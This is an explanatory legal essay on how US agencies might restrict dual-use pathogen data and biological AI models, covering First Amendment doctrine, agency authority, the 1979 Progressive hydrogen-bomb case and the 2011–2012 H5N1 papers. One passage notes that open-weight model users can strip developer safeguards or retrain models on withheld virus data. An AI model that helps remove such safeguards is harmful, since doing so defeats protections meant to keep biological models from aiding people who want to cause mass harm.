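# Legal controls on dual-use biological data and AI models: the First Amendment and agency authority

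## What would be controlled, and the two legal questions

Dual-use biological data are research data with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. Most of the concern is about functional data, which link a pathogen's genetic sequence to what the pathogen does, such as how well it spreads or escapes immunity. Vaccine developers rely on these measurements, but the same measurements could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Developers now also train AI models on biological data. Unlike general chatbots, these models learn mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences, and they can make predictions about sequences that no laboratory has tested. In a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed the danger that AI could help novices do what now takes training, and the separate danger that it could let experts do more than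 they can today.

An American agency that wants to restrict who may obtain such data or models faces two legal questions. The first is whether the restriction violates the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The second is which statute authorizes the restriction, since an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. These questions date back to at least 1979, when a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Recent examples include Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposal to restrict new pathogen data, and the June 2026 Commerce order on the AI company Anthropic's models. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a control over pathogen data or a biological model, so lawyers argue from cases about newspapers, pharmacy records, talk therapy and tariffs.

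### What a control can reach

In a hypothetical example, a university laboratory measures how well each of several hundred variants of an imaginary virus spreads. It records the results in a table, with each variant's genetic sequence and measurement in its own row. The table is a dataset, a file of recorded observations, and is small enough to e-mail. A scientist can read it, and a programmer can train a model on it.

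Now suppose a company trains a biological model on the table and much other data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it learns. The weights are also a file, usually far larger than the table, and no one can read them the way a scientist reads a table. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Open weights are weights that anyone may download.

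The company may instead offer hosted access, in which it keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Because customers never receive the model itself, the company can check who is asking, refuse some requests, keep records and close accounts.

A published file offers none of these controls. Every download of the virus table makes a complete copy that works as well as the original, and its holder can pass it on without the laboratory ever knowing. If the laboratory deletes the file, it stops further downloads from that one address and nothing else. A judge can order the laboratory to take the table down, but the order does not bind strangers in other countries who already have it. Open weights carry a further problem: a user can strip out the developer's safeguards, or train the model further on virus data that the developer deliberately left out. (Developers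 who withheld virus data from training have seen their models do worse on virus tasks, which is one reason the debate has moved towards controlling the data.)

So a control on a file has little effect unless it applies before publication. With a hosted model, a regulator can act later because the company can still withhold future answers. The need to act before publication creates much of the legal difficulty, because American courts are most suspicious when the government stops speech in advance.

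### The First Amendment question

A judge first asks whether the rule regulates speech. A rule covering the invented table very likely does. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even though the records were commercial data. A table that a scientist publishes for other scientists has, if anything, a stronger claim to count as speech.

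Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is a harder question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Its reasoning is that engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, whereas nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and weights instruct a machine rather than a person. The paper also gives a counterargument, that a language model's whole function is expressive, so a court may be unable to separate its functional parts from its expressive ones. That counterargument seems weaker for a biological model whose output is a DNA sequence or a predicted score. The publisher's page for the paper, titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), warns that the topic is outside the supervising team's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point.

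With hosted access, the argument is mostly about outputs. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs fit into categories of speech that the First Amendment protects less. Barthold (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*. He says most current proposals to regulate AI restrict speech by its content and would fail in court, leaving states only narrow room to act. But his examples are bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on AI expert advice, which differ greatly from a rule on who may query a virus model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as an amplified form of human speech. They add that the First Amendment also protects listeners, an argument that a customer denied access to a hosted model could make.

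If the rule does regulate speech, the judge asks whether it is content-based. A content-based rule singles out speech by its subject or message, while a content-neutral rule, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, applies whatever the speech is about. A ban on publishing "measurements of how well listed viruses spread" looks content-based, since an official has to read the file to know whether the ban covers it. The government would answer that it is concerned with what people can do with the file, not with any idea in it.

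How far that answer goes is uncertain, and two recent rulings point different ways. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that forced the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the video app or lose the American market. According to The Florida Bar (2025), the Court found the government's justification content-neutral because the aim was to stop China from capturing Americans' personal data, and it upheld the law under the easier test for content-neutral rules. Carlton Fields' *Top First Amendment Cases of the 2024-2025 Supreme Court Term* records that Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the law neutral. The comparison also has an obvious weakness, because the danger in the virus table comes from the measurements themselves rather than from who owns them, as it did with TikTok.

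The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is less favorable to a regulator. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy" for minors, and a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy challenged the ban. Eight Justices agreed that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech based on viewpoint and had to face strict scrutiny. Colorado had argued that the talk was treatment and therefore professional conduct, but the Court held that relabeling speech as conduct does not make it conduct. A law that restricts speech in the case at hand also does not get an easier test because most of what it covers is conduct. On this reasoning, an agency could not settle the matter by calling the virus table a "tool". However, Colorado's law took a side in a dispute, whereas a rule on virus measurements would regulate subject matter without favoring a view. Courts would still presume the rule invalid, but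 they object less to subject-matter regulation than to viewpoint discrimination.

The computer scientist Jeremy Straub makes a much broader claim in The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025). The Supreme Court wrote in *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972) that government may not restrict expression because of its message, ideas, subject matter or content. Straub's argument relies heavily on one word in that list, "content", which he reads as broader than the other three, so that the prohibition would apply to nearly any rule on AI-generated material outside schools.

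A prior restraint is a government order or licence rule that stops speech before publication, whereas later punishment is a prosecution or lawsuit after it. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw from it the test that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That wording is from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion. The Court's own short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so the threshold is less settled than they imply. Under Stewart's wording, a prior restraint on the virus table would be hard to justify. The damage would hardly be immediate, because anyone who downloaded the table would still need laboratory work, skill and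 time to cause harm.

A licence rule is also a prior restraint, which courts sometimes allow. If the laboratory needed permission before posting the table, the scheme would need clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Most of these requirements do not apply to a content-neutral permit rule. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for the release of AI models could meet these requirements, but they concede there is a real chance that a court would treat mandatory safety tests as content-based because the tests examine text.

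Federal law already allows punishment after publication in some cases, though prosecution cannot retract what has been published. It is a crime to distribute information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A scientist who posts the virus table for colleagues has no such purpose, so the statute would not apply to her.

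The answers to these questions determine how closely a court will examine the law. Strict scrutiny, the test for most content-based speech laws, requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny, the test for content-neutral speech laws, requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Rules on ordinary conduct need only a rational basis, and courts nearly always uphold them.

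Some acts mix conduct with expression, and for these courts use a version of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under the O'Brien test a rule on such conduct stands if it meets four conditions:

- The rule lies within the government's constitutional power.
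- It furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The incidental limit on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

If the scientist posts the virus table to protest secrecy in research and the government fines her, O'Brien's third condition decides which test applies. If the government wants to keep people from learning the measurements, its interest is in suppressing what the table communicates, and strict scrutiny replaces O'Brien. If the government is worried about what a computer does when it runs a file, its interest looks unrelated to expression. That second description fits model weights rather well but fits the table badly, because a person can read the table and learn something. The government could still say that it fears someone training a model on the table, not someone reading it.

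Different rules about the same table would therefore meet very different tests. The classifications below are probable, not certain.

| Invented rule | Probable classification | Probable test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may publish spread measurements for listed viruses without a licence. | Content-based prior restraint | Presumption that the rule is invalid; licensing safeguards at a minimum |
| Anyone who publishes such measurements pays a fine. | Content-based later punishment | Strict scrutiny |
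| Every website that hosts large research files, on any subject, must verify its users' identities. | Content-neutral rule | Intermediate scrutiny |
| A laboratory needs a permit before it runs the experiment. | Rule on conduct | Rational basis, or O'Brien if the work has an expressive element |

A law can survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that a ban on training and advising designated terrorist groups restricted speech based on its content, but upheld it on national-security grounds. However, that ban covered only speech given to, or coordinated with, particular groups, and did not restrict independent publication. No judge is likely to doubt that preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest. The dispute over the virus table would be about whether vetted access would work as well as a ban, and whether similar measurements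 are already public, in which case the rule would burden speech and add little safety.

### The authority question

If a court finds that no statute authorizes a rule, it can strike the rule down without reaching the First Amendment, so the question of agency authority may decide a case.

Judges now defer less to agencies when deciding whether a statute authorizes a control. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule making them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's experience. Congress can still grant an agency discretion, and judges then enforce the limits of that discretion. For example, a statute might let an agency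 control "technology", and the agency might count the virus table as technology. Under *Chevron* the agency would have won if that reading was reasonable, but now it has to persuade the judge that the reading is the best one.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used this reasoning against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, and a plan to move the country's electricity away from coal. A rule on spread measurements for a short list of viruses is very unlikely to fall under the doctrine. A licensing requirement for every capable AI model might, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could impose one.

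In testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025), a prominent supporter of narrower controls, asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, the authority to define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society. She also wanted Congress to task the White House science office with developing a targeted framework for biological data controls. Her request for authority suggests that existing powers are not a secure legal basis for such controls, though it does not prove that agencies lack the authority.

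The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency without new legislation. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world, but in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court Justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Act's long list of permitted actions includes powers to "regulate", "block" and "prohibit" imports and exports, but does not mention duties or taxes.

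The ruling restricts data controls less than it restricted tariffs. If the President forbade the sale of the virus table to a named foreign buyer, that would be prohibiting an export, which IEEPA does mention. But the statute also requires that the threat originate mainly outside the United States, and the order can reach only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These limits make it hard to apply IEEPA to an American laboratory that posts its own table for American readers. IEEPA also has an exception for informational materials, which any publisher of the table would invoke.

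The Justices split over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on it and rejected any exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, argued for an exception in foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception only for tariffs, a power that belongs to Congress alone in peacetime, and expressly declined to address other powers that touch foreign affairs. How the doctrine applies to a national-security control on data or model weights therefore remains open.

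The more ordinary route is export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute behind US controls on exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), keeping a list of controlled items and granting or refusing licences to export them. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. ECRA does not require a declared emergency. It also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on judicial review of agencies and the basis for *Loper Bright*, so a company that objects to an export rule has narrower access to judicial review than the fishing companies had in that case.

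All of these powers work by command. The government can also attach conditions to its money, which changes the legal position a good deal. If the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, paid for the virus table, it could require the laboratory to deposit it in a repository that vets its users. A laboratory that dislikes the term can decline the grant. NIH would still need a statute that lets it set the term, and the First Amendment would still limit what the term could require. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may define what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the programme. Under that rule, a term about data the grant produced looks fairly safe, but a term that forbade the laboratory to publish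 any virus data, whoever had paid for it, does not.

The government already uses funding to control research. Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* on new rules about which pathogen studies the government will support. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls, thought officials could apply them anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall feared they would discourage all infectious-disease research. Funding conditions bind only those who take the money, so they don't apply to a company that measures virus variants at its own expense and trains its own model on the results.

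## United States v. The Progressive (1979): stopping the publication of weapons science

The nearest American precedent for a court order against publishing dangerous science concerns a magazine article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished it early in 1979 for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He said he used only unclassified sources. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons did not work and kept citizens from debating them.

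The government learned of the article when the magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a good part of the text was secret by law and offered to help rewrite it. The editors replied that they would publish unless a court stopped them, and the government sued the next day. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge, temporarily barred publication on March 9 and heard full argument on March 26. He proposed that a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives mediate. When the parties did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction, which stops publication until the court has tried the case.

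### Secret from the moment of creation

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information enters this category without any official having to review or stamp it, and stays there until the government removes it. Even private work done without federal money counts as "born classified", as the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* explains. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, a column for New York lawyers, pointed out that this was unusual because the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information, or even classified it.

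Congress also prohibited disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it let the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happened. Congress had therefore already largely settled the question of authority, so most of the argument was about the First Amendment.

### Why the judge stopped the article

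Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that courts presume prior restraints invalid, then considered whether there was still a secret to protect. The magazine said any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government conceded that some of them were public but said that nobody had put them together before. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, swore that the public literature did not contain the manuscript's design concepts, and Warren agreed. Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill, because a writer who can tell which scattered facts matter and how they fit together gives readers something the facts alone do not.

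Judge Robert Warren worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement. A hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many capable scientists, and only five countries had one at the time.

Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe a cherished right but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war, which could not be corrected. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

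The disparity argument is too broad because it works for almost any catastrophe. An official who describes a large enough disaster can always say that censorship is the smaller mistake, however unlikely the disaster is, and the judge never said how likely it had to be.

### How the secret came out

In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction. The government had mistakenly declassified two of its reports, which sat for years on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, until officials noticed and removed them. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the central ideas. Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them, but he held that an official error did not put the reports in the public domain. He dismissed recent press articles on the subject as speculation. Under his reasoning, a dataset that the government posted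 by accident could remain legally secret even after years of downloads.

Meanwhile, other people were working out the secret in public. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, records that a Madison newspaper, *The Press Connection*, printed the letter in full on September 16.

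The Justice Department abandoned its case against The Progressive the next day. It also dropped its case against a student newspaper in Berkeley, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The federal appeals court dismissed the magazine's appeal on October 1 without ruling on the injunction's merits, and the magazine ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

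The precedent is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, for which the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning. It does not bind other courts, and no higher court has decided whether it was right. The injunction also failed in practice, even before people could share files worldwide in seconds.

### What harm justifies a prior restraint

The judge relied on an exception that the Supreme Court had described in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and officials had used it against Jay Near's paper, which accused the Minneapolis police of protecting gangsters. The Court struck the law down, but remarked that in wartime a government might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. Near's paper had nothing to do with war, but the aside became the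 starting point for arguments about national security and the press.

Warren thought that since 1931 machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers and that a nuclear war could now begin without warning, so he treated technical information about the hydrogen bomb as the modern equivalent of troop movements. The comparison is strained because the harm from publishing a bomb's design is not immediate. An enemy who learns a ship's sailing date can sink it that week, while someone who reads about a bomb's design needs years to use it. The design does stay useful for all that time, whereas the sailing date is worthless once the ship arrives, and that lasting usefulness is a good reason for secrecy.

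The Pentagon Papers case was a more recent obstacle. Justice Stewart's opinion, which Justice White joined, required the damage to be certain, direct, immediate and irreparable. Justice Brennan was stricter, requiring proof that publication would inevitably and directly cause harm comparable to endangering a ship already at sea, though he left open whether the government could suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

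Warren gave three reasons why *The Progressive*'s case differed from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers were a history of events at least three years old. In his reading, the government had shown little in that case beyond possible embarrassment. And no statute had authorized an injunction against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorized one against the magazine, which he called the "most vital difference". Justice Marshall had stressed in 1971 that Congress had considered giving the executive such a power and refused.

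It is doubtful that the article met Stewart's test. The judge found that it "could" let a medium-sized country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. In a later finding, he wrote that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up those same countries, but no finding in between establishes that it would speed them up.

He added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, because the harm was so grave. A government lawyer trying to stop the release of a pathogen dataset would quote that conclusion, but it is weak authority. The judge had a statute, so his ruling did not depend on it, and it conflicts with Marshall's view that courts should not supply a power that Congress has withheld.

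### From bombs to pathogens

The Federation of American Scientists told the court in a brief that recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from different organisms, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. The federation used this example to argue for settling such conflicts outside court. Vanzant, in *Dangerous Minds*, quotes the judge's summary of the brief, mistakes it for the court's own observation, and declares that the day has come.

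The case is only partly analogous to the invented virus table in the earlier examples. The American government had developed its hydrogen bomb in secret, so its experts could tell a judge which parts of Morland's article were correct and new. But universities and companies in many countries produce pathogen data, and no agency has a complete collection to check the table against, so a judge would find it much harder to decide whether the table revealed anything that was not already public.

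The equipment required, however, could help the government show immediate harm. A hydrogen bomb needs an industrial state, but Vanzant argues that anyone with basic knowledge and basic equipment could potentially re-create a virus from its published genetic sequence. If that were right, the danger would extend to small groups and arrive sooner. His evidence is falling DNA prices, off-the-shelf equipment and a student competition in genetic engineering, none of which shows that a novice can make a working pathogen. Measurements of how well variants spread also fall short of instructions for making one.

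The balance of risks changes most when the case concerns biological data. The judge could say that citizens did not need bomb designs to debate policy, but vaccine developers need measurements of how a virus spreads and escapes immunity. When federal researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and published the results, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said publication was necessary for better tests and treatments. Suppressing such data may lead to deaths, as may publishing it, so a court could no longer treat a wrongly granted injunction as the mistake that can be corrected later.

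In a case about biological data, the government would have no Atomic Energy Act to rely on. The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, and Congress has never written a counterpart for biology. Federal rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, control who may hold the physical material but do not make a laboratory's measurements secret. Gorman, in *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy* (2006), called controls on information a logical extension of those physical restrictions, but an agency cannot impose them without a statute.

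The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 does cover private inventions in biology. Under it, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret for up to a year and can renew the order indefinitely. The Act applies only to people who seek patents, so it does not cover a laboratory that posts its data without applying for one. Vanzant considers a similar law for biology, in which researchers would submit papers to a board with power to delay them, but he doubts that Congress has the constitutional power to pass it. That doubt seems overstated, since the Atomic Energy Act already applies to private writers who are not seeking patents. His other objections are stronger. An indefinite order would be a prior restraint, reviewers could not keep up with the volume of papers, and an author who disagreed could post the work anonymously.

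### What the executive can classify

The President can keep some information secret without a special statute. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Weapons of mass destruction are among the permitted subjects, but the order forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

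In most cases, whether officials can classify pathogen data depends on whether the government owns or controls it. If the Defense Department hired a laboratory to measure virus variants, officials could classify the resulting table. If a national laboratory trained a biological model on that table, they could probably classify the model's weights as well. They could not classify the same table if a company had made it with its own money and never worked for the government. Restricted Data differs from ordinary classification in this respect, because it would cover a company's bomb design from the day an engineer drew it.

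Classifying information does not by itself bar people outside the government from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but the government still had to ask a court to stop newspapers from publishing them.

Federally funded university research falls between these cases, and President Reagan set a policy for it in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, agencies should use classification. Before awarding a grant, agencies are supposed to decide whether the work needs to be classified. If they leave the work unclassified, they may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, except as a statute provides.

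Under the directive, the government must choose between a secret project and an open one. Vetted access, in which only approved scientists can obtain the virus table, does not fit this scheme unless a statute supports it. In 2006, the Congressional Research Service described NSDD-189 as still federal policy and doubted that classification would work in fields like biology that had little history of it. Most university biologists have no security clearance or secure building. But the directive is a presidential policy that a later President can replace, and it does not cover privately funded work. How it relates to conditions on research grants became a practical problem with the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011.

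### The proposal to classify AI research

Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI. Congress would authorize particular agencies to classify sensitive AI research, including work done outside government, and anyone who published it would face the same consequences as for publishing other classified information. They say no agency has this authority now. They concede that the First Amendment would protect academic research, and probably commercial research too. A court order enforcing the scheme would therefore, they acknowledge, be a classic prior restraint and have to meet Stewart's test.

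That is a high standard, and they do not claim that AI research in general meets it. The government could point to what nuclear weapons had done, whereas in September 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration for AI. They propose that Congress write provisions into the law that would justify a restraint. Congress can hold hearings and record findings about the danger, but judges decide what the First Amendment requires, and a finding about a whole field does little to show that one paper will surely cause harm.

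The parties in 1979 agreed that hydrogen bombs destroy cities but disagreed about whether one article would bring another country closer to having one. A government trying to suppress an AI paper, or a dataset for training a biological model, would have to prove the same kind of link between publication and a weapon. That link would have more steps, because someone must build the model, the model must work, and its user must then succeed in a laboratory.

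Mark and Scher raise a practical objection themselves. Nuclear weapons require materials that the public cannot easily get, while people can share AI research, and do some of it, on personal computers. They conclude that monitoring secrecy would be extremely difficult without a robust classification scheme. The same facts could just as well mean that research would leak even with such a scheme.

Morland complained in 2005 that the born-secret rule covers how nuclear weapons are used as well as how they are made, and so keeps the most dangerous public policy out of public discussion. A similar rule for AI could hide evidence of a model's dangers from the outside researchers best placed to check it.

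### Punishment after publication

The government has more legal power to punish a publication than to prevent one. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White, joined by Justice Stewart, wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify a prior restraint. After the Hansen letter appeared, the Justice Department considered charges under the Atomic Energy Act. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a news report from that September, described energy officials as more interested in finding the leakers than in prosecuting the newspaper. The department charged no one. Such prosecutions are rare partly because a public trial can confirm or reveal the secrets at issue, as Mark and Scher note.

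The most relevant criminal law for pathogens is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999 mainly with bomb-making instructions in mind. It applies to anyone who teaches or distributes information about how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, which includes biological weapons. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law applies even if the information is already public, such as facts from a library book.

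Distributing the information is a crime only if the distributor intends it to serve a violent federal crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. In 2020 an American soldier, Jarrett Smith, pleaded guilty under this law after he gave bomb-making instructions to people online, including an undercover agent who had talked of attacking a politician. Prosecutors had his messages, the recipient's stated plan and the instructions as evidence.

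Posting an open dataset usually meets none of these requirements. The scientist who posts the virus table for colleagues has no criminal intent, and since she does not know who will download it, she cannot know what a particular downloader plans. She may well realize that a stranger could misuse the table, but the statute requires more than awareness of a general risk. Prosecutors would also have to show that a list of spread measurements is information about making or using a weapon, which the defense would dispute. The case would be different if she e-mailed the table to a man who had told her he wanted to start an epidemic.

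The Atomic Energy Act is much easier to violate, because "reason to believe" is enough. Morland's editors sincerely thought that publication would benefit the United States, but Warren still found that they had reason to believe it would harm the country. If Congress used the same phrase in a law on pathogen data, the law would cover many scientists who publish in good faith. But it would be content-based, so it would probably face strict scrutiny.

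## The H5N1 papers (2011 to 2012): redaction, grant conditions and a Dutch export licence

In late 2011 the US government wanted to keep parts of two biology papers out of print but had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for biology. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model human flu. The natural virus seldom infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012).

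The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. NIH realized that the results could be misused only after both men had submitted their papers.

### A request without legal force

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. The board reviewed the manuscripts in October 2011 and concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS adopted this advice and sent it to the authors and editors.

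Nobody had to follow the board's advice, and HHS has no power over what journals print. In 2005, HHS tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish a paper on botulinum toxin. The same year, the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, and the editor of *Science* said he would have printed it even if the board had voted against it. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) cites his remark as evidence that voluntary restraint will sometimes fail.

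In 2016 the board wrote that officials cannot legally order cuts to a paper, limit who reads it or classify it unless the government owns or controls it.

The First Amendment allows officials to ask journals to withhold research details. Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, concluded that the board's request was lawful, but that forcing journals to comply would usually be an unconstitutional prior restraint. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade people not to speak but may not threaten government punishment to silence them. HHS also funded both laboratories, so its request could be more coercive than one from a body with no control over their funding. If NIH had hinted that Fouchier's next grant depended on cutting his paper, he would have had a much stronger argument that the request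 was really an order.

Both journals voluntarily held the papers back during the debate. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers, including both groups, agreed to pause this kind of work briefly, but the pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization (WHO) panel recommended publishing in full. NIH then asked the authors for revised manuscripts, and at the end of March the board reversed its position, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and a revised version of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

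The majority thought the data posed no immediate threat to public health or national security and might help health officials watch for a pandemic. It relied partly on a classified briefing and unpublished data about the disease, so outsiders could not fully check its reasons. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained to NIH that flaws in the review had led to a flawed decision.

HHS accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors said they had relied on their own judgment and an independent assessment they had commissioned. They also ruled out redacting key details in future or sharing them only with chosen readers.

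### Why the plan for private sharing failed

The board wanted the government to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and HHS began working out how. As Gottron and Shea explain, somebody would have had to store the details, decide who qualified then and in later years, and penalize recipients who passed them on. Recipients would also have wanted to publish research that built on the details, and those publications could have revealed them.

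The journals were not set up to restrict access to data. *Science*'s editors supported an international system to give access to people with a need to know, while *Nature*'s editors would not limit access to data submitted to them.

Withholding the details posed a harder problem internationally. Under WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share flu virus samples and in return receive benefits from the research. A country that had supplied a virus might have seen secret results as a breach of that bargain and stopped sending samples, which would have weakened the surveillance that the research was supposed to help. Other countries' export laws might also have kept the details from scientists who qualified to receive them.

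American policy offered no obvious legal basis either, because Reagan's directive NSDD-189 allowed no category between classified and open research unless a statute provided for one. If the government had held the only copy of the details, journalists could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, though Kraemer and Gostin think officials have fairly broad discretion to refuse.

Controlled access may still be possible despite these obstacles. The government already vets researchers who want to handle certain dangerous pathogens, and NIH committees decide who may obtain some human genetic data. Gottron and Shea thought enough federal investment might solve the practical problems. But officials were trying to build a system in a few months, for results that Fouchier had already announced at a conference in Malta. In 2016 the board still described efforts to create such a system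 as unsuccessful.

### Publication review as the price of a grant

NIH could have tried to include a review clause in the grants before the work began. The clause's validity would depend on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from offering a benefit on the condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right. But the government may also choose what to fund, and courts have struggled to distinguish that choice from an unconstitutional condition.

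In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred staff in federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The clinics could still discuss abortion through separate programmes funded with other money. The Court treated the rule as a limit on what the government chose to fund, not a penalty on the clinics for their views.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court instead struck down a funding condition. Congress had required groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court reasoned that the condition made an organization profess a belief as its own, which it could not then disavow outside its federally funded work.

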